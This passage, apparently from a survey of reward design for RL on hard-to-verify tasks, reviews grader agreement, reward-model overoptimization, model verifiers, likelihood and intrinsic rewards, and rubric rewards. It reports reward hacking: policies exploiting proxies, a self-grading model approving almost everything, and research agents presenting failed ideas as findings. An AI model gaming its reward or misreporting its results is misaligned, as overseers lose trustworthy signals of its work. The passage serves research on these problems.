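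Wei points out that preparation can make a task easier to check. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to grade, and a good set of tests makes a program nearly as easy to check. A list of famous Dutch footballers helps to check the answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a grader would still have to look up anyone who isn't on it. A grader can't use a list to determine whether a patient received good advice.

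### How often experts agree

Medicine has the most detailed figures on disagreement between graders, because of HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations. Its graders decide whether a response meets each of several written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, each case being one criterion applied to one response.

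A poor grader can still agree with physicians most of the time. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Researchers therefore often use macro F1, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". Each F1 score combines precision (the share of the grader's verdicts of that kind that match the physicians') and recall (the share of the physicians' verdicts of that kind that the grader finds). The grader that always answers "met" scores 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is only 0.435.

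Another measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If two graders agree 80% of the time and chance would produce 65%, kappa is 0.15 / 0.35, or about 0.43.

Borgohain and Mariathas report a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original model grader. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 responses and got 0.707. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, compares physicians with each other and with newer model graders. *ClinConsensus* (2026) tested its own judge model against two groups of physicians in China. In law and finance, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models grade responses to 101 tasks.

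| Test (macro F1) | Experts with each other | Model grader with experts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, 52 cases, in *JHealthBench-L* | 0.728 | 0.667–0.674 |
| Japanese cases in *JHealthBench-L* | 0.756 | |
| *ClinConsensus* | | 0.844 and 0.808 |
| *PRBench* | 0.813 | 0.765–0.802 |

The levels are hard to compare across rows, because the criteria differ and some are more concrete than others. Within a row, the best model graders agree with the experts almost as much as the experts agree with each other. In *PRBench*, GPT-4.1's kappa with the experts (0.605) was slightly higher than the experts' kappa with each other (0.589).

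Matching another expert is still a modest standard for a reward. The two Japanese physicians' scores for a whole response differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. If two responses to a prompt score 0.6 and 0.7, the order could easily depend on who graded them. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so it would cancel out a physician's strictness if it were the same for every response. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that general strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Nearly 82% was specific to the case, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians barely changed the rate of disagreement.

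Better criteria may not solve this either. An independent expert endorsed 93.9% of the criteria in *PRBench*, so the professionals mostly agreed on what a good answer needed, but they disagreed more about whether a given answer had it. In HealthBench, disagreement was rare for clearly good responses and much more common for borderline ones, although Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality using the same verdicts, so part of this pattern is automatic. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer, more complete questions should therefore help a little, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

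Combining judgements can raise agreement above the level two individuals reach with each other. The adjudicated verdicts in *JHealthBench-L* agreed with one physician at 0.858 and with the other at 0.898, well above the two physicians' agreement with each other. Some of that increase is built in, since the final verdicts came from theirs. Combining several judgements does remove some of the noise, but it also multiplies the cost of scoring.

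### Learning a reward from comparisons

Preference reward models avoid the need for written criteria. Suppose such a model currently gives response A a score of 2 and response B a score of 1. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap into the probability that a person prefers A:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2-1)}} \approx 0.73$$

The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is about 0.31, and training slightly widens the gap between the two scores. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training moves the scores in the opposite direction, with a gradient nearly three times as large.

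Because only the gap between the two answers' scores counts, the reward model cannot distinguish strong disagreement among experts from indifference. If half of them strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, the best fit is a gap of zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the two answers apart.

### Why optimizing the score too hard backfires

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a policy is trained against an imperfect reward model. The experiment needed too many comparisons to use people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this "gold" model and used most of them to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against the proxies using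 both PPO and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ responses and the one with the highest proxy score is selected.

The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score well, with $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

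The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later loss. Their values depend on the method and the proxy. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n score would peak at $d = 2.5$, 1.25 above its starting level, and return to that level at $d = 5$. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on samples of up to 1,000 responses and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

This happens partly because selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A response that scores 2 points above average can then be expected to be only 1 point above average in true quality. However, Gao and colleagues show that errors of this kind shrink the gain but never reverse it, so the fall in true quality must have another cause. A likely one is that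 the policy produces kinds of responses that the reward model rarely saw in training, for which a high score no longer indicates quality.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this KL penalty result may depend on their settings.

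Some later methods train the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a reward model, because the policy still learns from a limited set of comparisons.

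Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the safe amount of optimization depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain in true quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

They compare training to picking the best of many random draws. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve averages 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.5, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.2, so each tenfold increase in draws adds less than the one before.

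Under this rule, collecting more preferences is a very slow way to solve the problem. Ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Where data is the limit, doubling the gain requires multiplying $\log M$ by four, so a developer with a thousand comparisons would need about a trillion. The formula closely fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. But the theory assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality, so it does not directly cover a developer who collects new comparisons on the policy's latest mistakes. The gold standard in these experiments was itself a 70-billion-parameter model, so they do not show how people would have rated the results.

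### Biases in judges

Random errors partly cancel out over many training examples, but a bias pushes the policy the same way every time. Length is a well-known source of bias. The 2024 work on direct alignment found that smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. This suggests that a policy can find other shortcuts when one is removed.

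Judges with detailed criteria may be less easily swayed by length. In *PRBench*, three models wrote responses nearly twice as long as the best-scoring ones but scored lower. The models also differed in ability, so this was not a controlled test.

A judge may also favour the response it reads first, a confident tone, or text from its own family of models. Swapping the order of two responses tests for order bias, and rewriting the same content in more hesitant language tests for bias towards confidence. *JHealthBench-L* guards against bias towards related models by reporting a second grader's ranking whenever the main grader and the model being graded come from the same developer.

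### A test graded by the people who knew the answer

Kirgis and colleagues tried to get the most reliable judgement available for an open-ended task. They took the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting when tabular data has changed. For each question, an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write a paper answering it. Researchers who had written the original submissions then graded the agent's papers.

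The agents did nearly all the engineering, including literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Both papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that the failure of a few signals did not show that no useful signal existed.

Checking only whether the code ran and the results were reproducible would have missed this. AI reviewers caught part of it. The agents had a copy of the model review their drafts, and in up to fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same problems as the experts but listed the fatal ones among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave that verdict too much weight. The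 experts helped mainly by identifying which flaws mattered most.

The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approaches. One experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and produced similar failures, so the result does not depend on a single model. The method is far too slow to serve as a reward, because each paper needs days of reading by an expert on its exact question.

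### Does this limit progress?

Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls the verifier's law. The tasks best suited to this training have an agreed standard of success, quick checks that can run in large numbers, little noise, and scores that rank many solutions. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years and to remain much weaker elsewhere. As evidence, he notes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so this record contains few of the cases that could test his law.

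Being able to check a result may not be enough to train a model. Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, says the model must also be able to restart the task and attempt it many times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), calls this "grindability". Checking whether an agent has bought the right item from a website is easy, but a thousand copies of the agent can't practise on Amazon's real checkout page, so developers have to build imitation websites. Patel thinks this helps explain why AI has improved more slowly at using computers than at coding.

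Businesses, court cases and elections are much harder to simulate. Their results may take years to arrive, and nobody can rerun an election many times to find out which speech won it. Patel concludes that models need to learn from far fewer examples, including from their daily work. In one version of his proposal, a user gives a week of work a thumbs up, and the model then absorbs what it learned. This needs no automatic check, but the reward is again human approval, which has the weaknesses of any preference judgement.

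Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more optimistic. In early 2026, Patel pressed him in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* on how far his forecasts depend on verification. Amodei gave a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" concerned tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still almost certain that AI would become able to do these tasks, because he already saw substantial generalization from verifiable tasks to others. He gave no measurements to support this, and the published evidence on transfer is mixed.

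The problem would also shrink if judges improved along with the models they train. Agreement with experts is a poor measure of this improvement, because a judge better than a single expert will still disagree with that expert about as often as a colleague does. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable AI reviewer of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning, and they are somewhat encouraged that AI reviews rejected the agents' papers. But both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Adding some good papers to the test would show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad ones.

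## Rewards from reference answers, later events and the model itself

Even when no simple program can check a response, it may be possible to compare it with an expert's answer or, if it is a prediction, with later events. Where neither exists, some researchers derive a reward from the model's own behaviour, such as how confidently or consistently it answers. These methods need neither human judgments of each response nor a list of criteria, although developers can also turn reference answers into rubrics.

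### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

A program that compares text rejects many right answers. If the reference answer to a physics question is 4.9 J and the model writes 4.9 N·m, the program marks the answer wrong even though the two quantities are equal. A model verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing.

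Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *General-Reasoner*, built a small verifier of this kind and a set of questions to use with it. They started from about 5 million instructions collected from the web, returned to the original pages for the human-written answers, and used Gemini models to pick out questions with short answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash then attempted each question eight times, and the researchers dropped those it always or never got right. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects from physics to finance. The verifier has 1.5 billion parameters, learned from Gemini's verdicts, and writes a short chain of thought before giving its own.

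The verifier accepted 78.7% of 50,000 answers that Gemini had accepted, while a rule-based checker accepted 22.2%. The sample contains no answers that Gemini rejected, so a verifier that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and the test measures only how many right answers each checker misses.

The choice of verifier had a much smaller effect on training. After 120 steps with the model verifier, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 60.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in many subjects, compared with 58.1% with the rules. On SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, the gap was 0.4 points. A verifier that misses most right answers still rewards some, so the policy may learn more slowly but in roughly the right direction. The range of questions seems to have mattered more. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on all subjects scored 39.5% on SuperGPQA, compared with 35.6% for one trained only on the mathematics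 questions.

Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with longer and less tidy answers in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*. They used 773,000 school mathematics questions and 638,000 university exam questions in at least 48 subjects. The exam questions were originally multiple-choice, but the researchers removed the wrong options so that the model had to write its own answer. By their count, only 60.3% of the mathematics questions and 45.4% of the exam questions had a single numerical answer that a rule can check.

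Their verifier has 7 billion parameters and learned from 160,000 judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size. The verifier can answer yes or no, or give a soft reward equal to the probability it assigns to "yes". The soft reward helped on the exam questions under two of the three training algorithms and made no difference under the third.

The verifier's advantage grew with the amount of training data. With 20,000 training questions, a policy trained with rules scored 26.2% on the university questions, and one trained with the verifier scored 30.8%. With 100,000 questions, the rule-trained policy's score fell to 16.9%, while the verifier-trained policy's score rose to 35.0%. The rule accepted any response that contained the reference text, so the policy might have learned to mention many possible answers, but Su and colleagues do not establish the cause.

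In their main experiment, the best 7-billion-parameter policy scored 31.2%, up from 15.0% before training, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 22.6%. Su and colleagues (2026) present this 8.6-point lead as their main result in the published version. But Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test, and the verifier that rewarded the policy during training had been trained on that model's judgments. Some of the policy's lead over the rule-trained policies could therefore come from learning what this grader accepts.

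This matters less if the grader is reliable, and a reference answer makes grading easier. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and GPT-4o agreed with each other on these questions with a kappa above 0.86, well above the figure for the experts in *PRBench*, who had criteria but no reference answer. The models' agreement could partly reflect shared mistakes, but the 2026 version also reports high agreement between models and people when both have a reference answer.

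### Rewarding the probability of the reference answer

Another approach needs no verifier. The policy writes a chain of thought $z$ for a question $x$, and the training program then inserts the reference answer $y^*$ and calculates how probable the policy finds it. In the simplest version, this probability is the reward. A variant subtracts the probability that the policy gives the reference answer without any reasoning:

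$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

Suppose the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.20 without reasoning, 0.45 after chain A and 0.15 after chain B. Chain A gets a reward of 0.45 − 0.20 = +0.25, and chain B gets 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. Training makes chain A more likely and chain B less likely, without the policy writing an answer to be graded.

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a version called VeriFree, which subtracts the average probability for the other chains in the group. With only A and B in the group, the rewards would be +0.30 and −0.30. The choice of baseline matters most when every chain is bad. If two chains led to probabilities of 0.15 and 0.10, comparing them with each other would reinforce the better one, even though the policy did better with no reasoning.

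VeriFree is justified when exactly one string counts as right, because the probability of that string is then the chance that a sampled answer matches it. After chain A, an exact-match checker would give 45% of sampled answers a reward of 1 and the rest 0, while VeriFree always gives 0.45. The average reward is the same, but the training signal is less noisy. VeriFree also saves memory and time because it needs no second model or sampled answer.

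VeriFree also trains the policy to produce the reference answer directly, and it weights this part of the update by the same probability. The weight keeps the policy from learning to write the right answer after reasoning that points to a different one. If a chain of thought concludes there are 7 apples and the reference answer is 6, the probability of "6" is low, so the update does little to teach the policy to answer "6" after that reasoning.

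Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from Ma and colleagues' collection and compared VeriFree with training on Ma and colleagues' verifier. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Test | Before training | Model verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
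| Qwen3-8B | SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

The two rewards gave nearly the same result, so the verifier was unnecessary for these questions. However, Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose reference answers were shorter than seven tokens, and both tests are multiple-choice.

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls quickly as an answer gets longer. If the policy gives each token a probability of 0.9, a 7-token answer has a probability of 0.48, a 50-token answer 0.005, and a 500-token answer about $10^{-23}$. For long answers, the differences in probability between good and bad chains of thought become too small to use.

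Familiar wording also gets a higher reward. If the reference is "myocardial infarction" and the policy's reasoning leads it to write "heart attack", the reference may have a low probability even though the diagnosis is right. The policy then learns to match the reference writer's vocabulary as well as to get the diagnosis right. Zhou and colleagues found that accepting several equivalent answers helped only slightly, but they tested this on mathematics, where equivalent answers vary much less than in prose.

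*RLPR* (2025), which trained on the non-mathematical questions in Ma and colleagues' collection, averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. An answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 therefore scores 0.9 at any length. But a decisive word counts no more than any other. If the probability of "not" in a 20-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the average falls by only about 0.04.

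The average still works well as a measure of correctness. *Checking the Checkers* reports that on general questions the average reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for rules. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A verifier that outputs only yes or no produces many ties, which may explain part of its lower ROC-AUC.

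JEPO, a method by Tang and colleagues, uses the logarithm of the probability, so that a rise from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1. This keeps the reward usable for long answers. But unlike VeriFree, JEPO trains the policy on the reference answer with full weight after every chain of thought, good or bad. Zhou and colleagues, who call it by its earlier name, JLB, suggest that this is one reason it did worse than training with a verifier in Tang and colleagues' experiments. P2S applies likelihood rewards to single reasoning steps.

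The same idea can apply to fiction. In *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025), Gurung and Lapata trained a model to plan the next chapter of a novel. They rewarded each plan according to how much it helped a story-writing model predict the novel's actual next chapter. A chapter is too long for its raw probability to be useful, so they measured the relative improvement in perplexity, which averages over the tokens. In paired comparisons, human readers mostly preferred chapters written from the trained model's plans.

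This result is encouraging because nobody had to define what makes a chapter good. But the reward measures how well a plan anticipates one author's choices, so an excellent plan for a different plot would score badly. The method works only if learning to plan the chapter the author wrote also teaches the model to plan good chapters in general.

### Questions that later events settle

A program can score a forecast about next month's interest rates, but only after the central bank announces its decision. Developers can avoid the wait by using questions about past events, as long as the model has no access to the outcomes.

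The outcome can leak to the model in several ways. The model may have read about it during pretraining, so the event has to come after its pretraining data ends. A web search may return an article from after the event, or an old page updated since, so any supporting material has to come from an archive with reliable dates. The question itself can also reveal the outcome, because someone who writes questions from news reports will ask whether a particular minister will resign mainly because the minister did. The test questions should come later than all the training outcomes, since a model that has learned who won an election can also answer many questions about what followed.

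A common reward for a yes-or-no question is the negative Brier score, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$R = -(p-o)^2$$

Under this rule, a model earns the highest average reward by reporting the probability it believes. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.7 earns −0.21 on average, while 0.5 earns −0.25 and 1.0 earns −0.30. A reward based only on which side of 50% the forecast fell on would be the same for 0.51 and 1.0.

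GRPO can undo this property when it divides by the standard deviation. Suppose the event has a 70% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.95. The 0.95 forecast scores 0.09 better if the event happens and 0.41 worse if it doesn't, so the honest forecast of 0.7 scores better on average. But with two responses, the division turns any gap between the scores into +1 and −1. The overconfident forecast then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, so training favours it.

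In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues removed this division when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions and generated questions. The model also received news headlines from before the outcome. With the Brier score as its reward, it roughly matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a much stronger general model. It was also better calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities were closer to how often events happened.

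Real outcomes are an unusually independent source of reward because the policy cannot influence them by writing persuasively. But they are noisy. Even when an event really has a 90% chance of happening, a forecast of 90% will get a very poor score one time in ten, so training needs many questions to separate skill from luck. An outcome also shows only what followed the decision people made. If a patient recovers after an operation, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered without it. Resolved questions are therefore much better suited to training forecasters than advisers.

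### Agreement and confidence as rewards

Some methods use no outside information about the answer at all. They reward signals that researchers have found to go along with correctness:

| Signal | Method | What earns a high reward |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | TTRL | Giving the final answer that most of the sampled responses give |
| Self-certainty | Intuitor | Making predictions that concentrate on a few possible next tokens |
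| Semantic entropy | EMPO | Giving an answer with the same meaning as many others in the group |
| Gradient norm | VIGOR | Writing a response that would change the model little if it trained on it |
| Reasoning structure | SARL | Moving between several kinds of reasoning step in a well-connected pattern |

Semantic entropy measures how much the responses differ in meaning. If a share $p_c$ of the responses falls into meaning group $c$, the entropy is $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. With eight responses, it is 0 when they all agree and 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings. The method needs another model to decide which responses mean the same thing.

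In mathematics, these signals can work about as well as correct answers. In *SARL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on past AIME problems with GRPO. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 64.5% to 71.7% with correct answers as the reward, 71.5% with semantic entropy, 71.1% with majority vote and 72.2% with their own structure reward. Random rewards have also improved Qwen models in mathematics, and the main comparison has no random-reward run, so these gains may mostly reflect what the model could already do.

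Majority voting is hard to apply to open-ended tasks because it needs a final answer that can recur, and no two essays are the same. Semantic entropy can still group essays by meaning, but agreement between essays is weak evidence of their quality. When Wang and colleagues used semantic entropy to train a model on open-ended prompts, its score on WildBench, a test built from real user requests, fell slightly from 29.91 to 29.20.

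The gradient norm is harder to interpret. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, calculate how strongly the model's parameters would change if it trained on its own response, and they prefer responses that would cause a small change. They see such responses as a better fit with what the model has already learned. For a response of $T$ tokens with gradient $g$, the raw score is

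$$S = -\sqrt{T}\,\lVert g \rVert$$

The $\sqrt{T}$ corrects a bias towards long responses. The contributions of different tokens partly cancel, so the average gradient shrinks as a response grows, from about 180 at 250 tokens to about 90 at 1,000. Without the correction, the policy learned to write much longer responses, and its accuracy collapsed. The algorithm then ranks the responses in each group and spaces their rewards evenly from −1 to +1.

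Training with the gradient norm on mathematics problems without their answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics average from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 67.1% for training on correct answers and 66.5% for self-certainty. But the smaller Qwen2.5-3B got worse outside mathematics when trained without answers. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 36.9% to 38.2% with training on correct answers, but fell to 32.7% with the gradient norm and 24.5% with self-certainty. Mathematics results alone would not have revealed this problem, because self-certainty raised the same model's mathematics average by nearly 9 points.

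### Rewarding the shape of the reasoning

Wang and colleagues' own reward is the most ambitious because it depends only on how the reasoning is organized, not on the answer. A small model turns each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar steps, such as those for planning, calculation or checking. Each group becomes a point on a map, and a line connects two points if a step from one group directly follows a step from the other.

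The reward combines two properties of the map. The clustering coefficient $C$ measures how often two neighbours of a point are also connected to each other, and $L$ is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two points:

$$\text{SR} = \frac{1}{2}C + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If a response plans, then calculates, then checks, the map is a chain of three points. No point has two neighbours that are connected to each other, so $C = 0$, and $L = 4/3$, which gives a reward of 0.43. If the response then returns to planning, the chain becomes a triangle with $C = 1$ and $L = 1$, and the reward rises to its maximum of 1. This increase doesn't depend on whether the plan is sensible or the calculation is right.

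On WildBench, this reward raised Qwen3-4B's score from 29.91 to 40.26 with PPO and to 39.01 with GRPO. Direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs, reached only 30.34. The largest gains were in code, from 14.7 to 30.1, and mathematics, from 16.4 to 27.7. Planning rose from 36.2 to 45.9 and creative writing from 51.0 to 57.1.

The model probably did not learn much about planning or code from a reward that does not distinguish sense from nonsense. Training may have changed how the model used abilities it already had. Average response length fell from 2,678 tokens to 2,303, and training had a limit of 4,096. If the test had a similar limit, shorter reasoning would have let more responses reach an answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit the reward and that their checks do not show whether individual chains of thought are sound. They also acknowledge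 that the WildBench scores come from automated judges and vary with the judge.

### How shared errors grow

Rewards from the model itself work when right answers are more consistent than wrong ones. Suppose a policy gets a question right 40% of the time and spreads its wrong answers evenly over twelve alternatives, at 5% each. The right answer usually wins the vote among sampled answers, and training makes it more common. If a popular misconception accounts for the other 60% instead, the misconception usually wins and right answers then get no reward. Further training can make the wrong answer nearly unanimous, so agreement rises just as it does in the first case.

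Confidence has the same weakness, because a model can be confident about a false claim that appeared often in its training data. Sampling more responses does not help, since they all come from the same model. Intrinsic rewards are therefore most dangerous on subjects where common belief differs from expert knowledge, including much of medicine and law.

A model that grades its own responses can also raise its reward by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* measured this on IFEval, an instruction-following test whose results a program can check. The same model wrote the responses and judged whether they met each requirement. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1% by step 400 while its measured reward improved, which the researchers attribute to the model approving almost everything. They stabilized training with a penalty for indiscriminate approval and with labelled examples, which kept the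 grader accurate but brought back some of the outside information that self-grading was supposed to replace.

### Tasks that remain without a reward

A model verifier or a likelihood reward requires a good answer that someone has already written, and works best when other good answers would closely resemble that one. Forecasting requires a public outcome, clear terms for settling the question, and evidence from before the event. Rewards based on the model's own signals require only prompts as data, but the model must already give the right answer more often than any single wrong one. Developers still need some labelled examples to check whether it does.

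Much professional and personal work meets none of these conditions. A doctor's written advice about an operation can serve as a reference, but another doctor might reasonably advise the opposite, and the patient's recovery won't show which of them was right. A legal strategy, a research plan and a letter of condolence raise similar problems. For these tasks, someone has to describe what a good response contains.

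## Rubrics and language-model judges as rewards

Rubrics are lists of grading criteria. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace them to educational assessment, where they turn a grader's general impression into standards that other graders can apply. The most detailed rubrics, like those in HealthBench, break quality down into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "recommends a CT scan". In training, a judge has to apply the criteria to every response the policy generates.

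### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the basic method. Working at the data company Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Each prompt came with a reference answer. The method has four steps:

1. A strong model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) reads the prompt and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It labels each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, which means a common mistake.
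2. The policy writes 16 responses to the prompt.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, judges each response against the criteria, and its verdicts become a reward between 0 and 1.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the policy.

Step 1 happens once, before training. The finished rubrics have 7.5 criteria on average, near the bottom of the permitted range.

One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because correcting the whole deficit quickly is risky. The rubric's two Essential criteria are applying the formula correctly and recommending about 150 mEq. Its three Important criteria are explaining why the dose is partial, writing out the calculation and using the patient's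 measurements. One Optional criterion covers what the measurements mean, and one Pitfall covers the risks of overcorrection.

### Turning the criteria into one score

In explicit aggregation, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

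Gunjal and colleagues weight Essential criteria at 1.0, Important at 0.7, Optional at 0.3 and Pitfall at 0.9, where meeting a Pitfall criterion means avoiding the mistake. The weights in a rubric with one criterion of each kind add up to 2.9. A response that fails only the Important criterion scores 2.2/2.9, or 0.76, and one that fails only the Essential criterion scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. The formula becomes the ordinary RLVR reward when there is only one criterion and the judge is a program.

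The gap of 0.10 is surprisingly small. Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, a response that misses an Essential criterion is invalid, but the formula still gives it about two-thirds of full marks and lets other points make up the difference.

The weights in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 5.3. Suppose response A recommends 400 mEq, far more than the reference answer, but meets every other criterion. It scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. Response B recommends the right dose but leaves out two Important items, the written-out multiplication and some of the patient's measurements. It scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. If both are in the same group, GRPO will give the response with the wrong dose the higher advantage.

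The Pitfall criteria are also worded inconsistently. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase these criteria positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", but their instructions to the rubric-writing model require many to begin with "Does not mention". The bicarbonate Pitfall, for example, describes a response that does not mention the risks of overcorrection. If a judge took that wording literally, the formula would award 0.9 for leaving out the warning.

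In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the response and the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives one rating from 1 to 10, which the program rescales to between 0 and 1. Because the weights aren't fixed, a good judge can treat a dangerous dose as decisive, however well the response does otherwise. This method also takes one judgement per response instead of seven or eight, but nobody can see how much each criterion contributed. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results with implicit aggregation and describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle.

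### How much the rubrics helped

The main result is a gain of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Both are relative gains over direct rating, in which GPT-4o-mini scores each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric or reference answer. A 31% gain would therefore raise a score of 20% to about 26%.

A second experiment isolates the sources of the improvement. Gunjal and colleagues trained the same model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others:

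| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Direct rating | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Replacing direct rating with the best rubrics added 12 points. Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 of them, and turning that answer into a rubric added the other 4.2. Rubrics written without a reference did about as well as the reference answer alone. Much of a rubric's benefit therefore seems to come from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, which is a problem for tasks where nobody has written a good answer.

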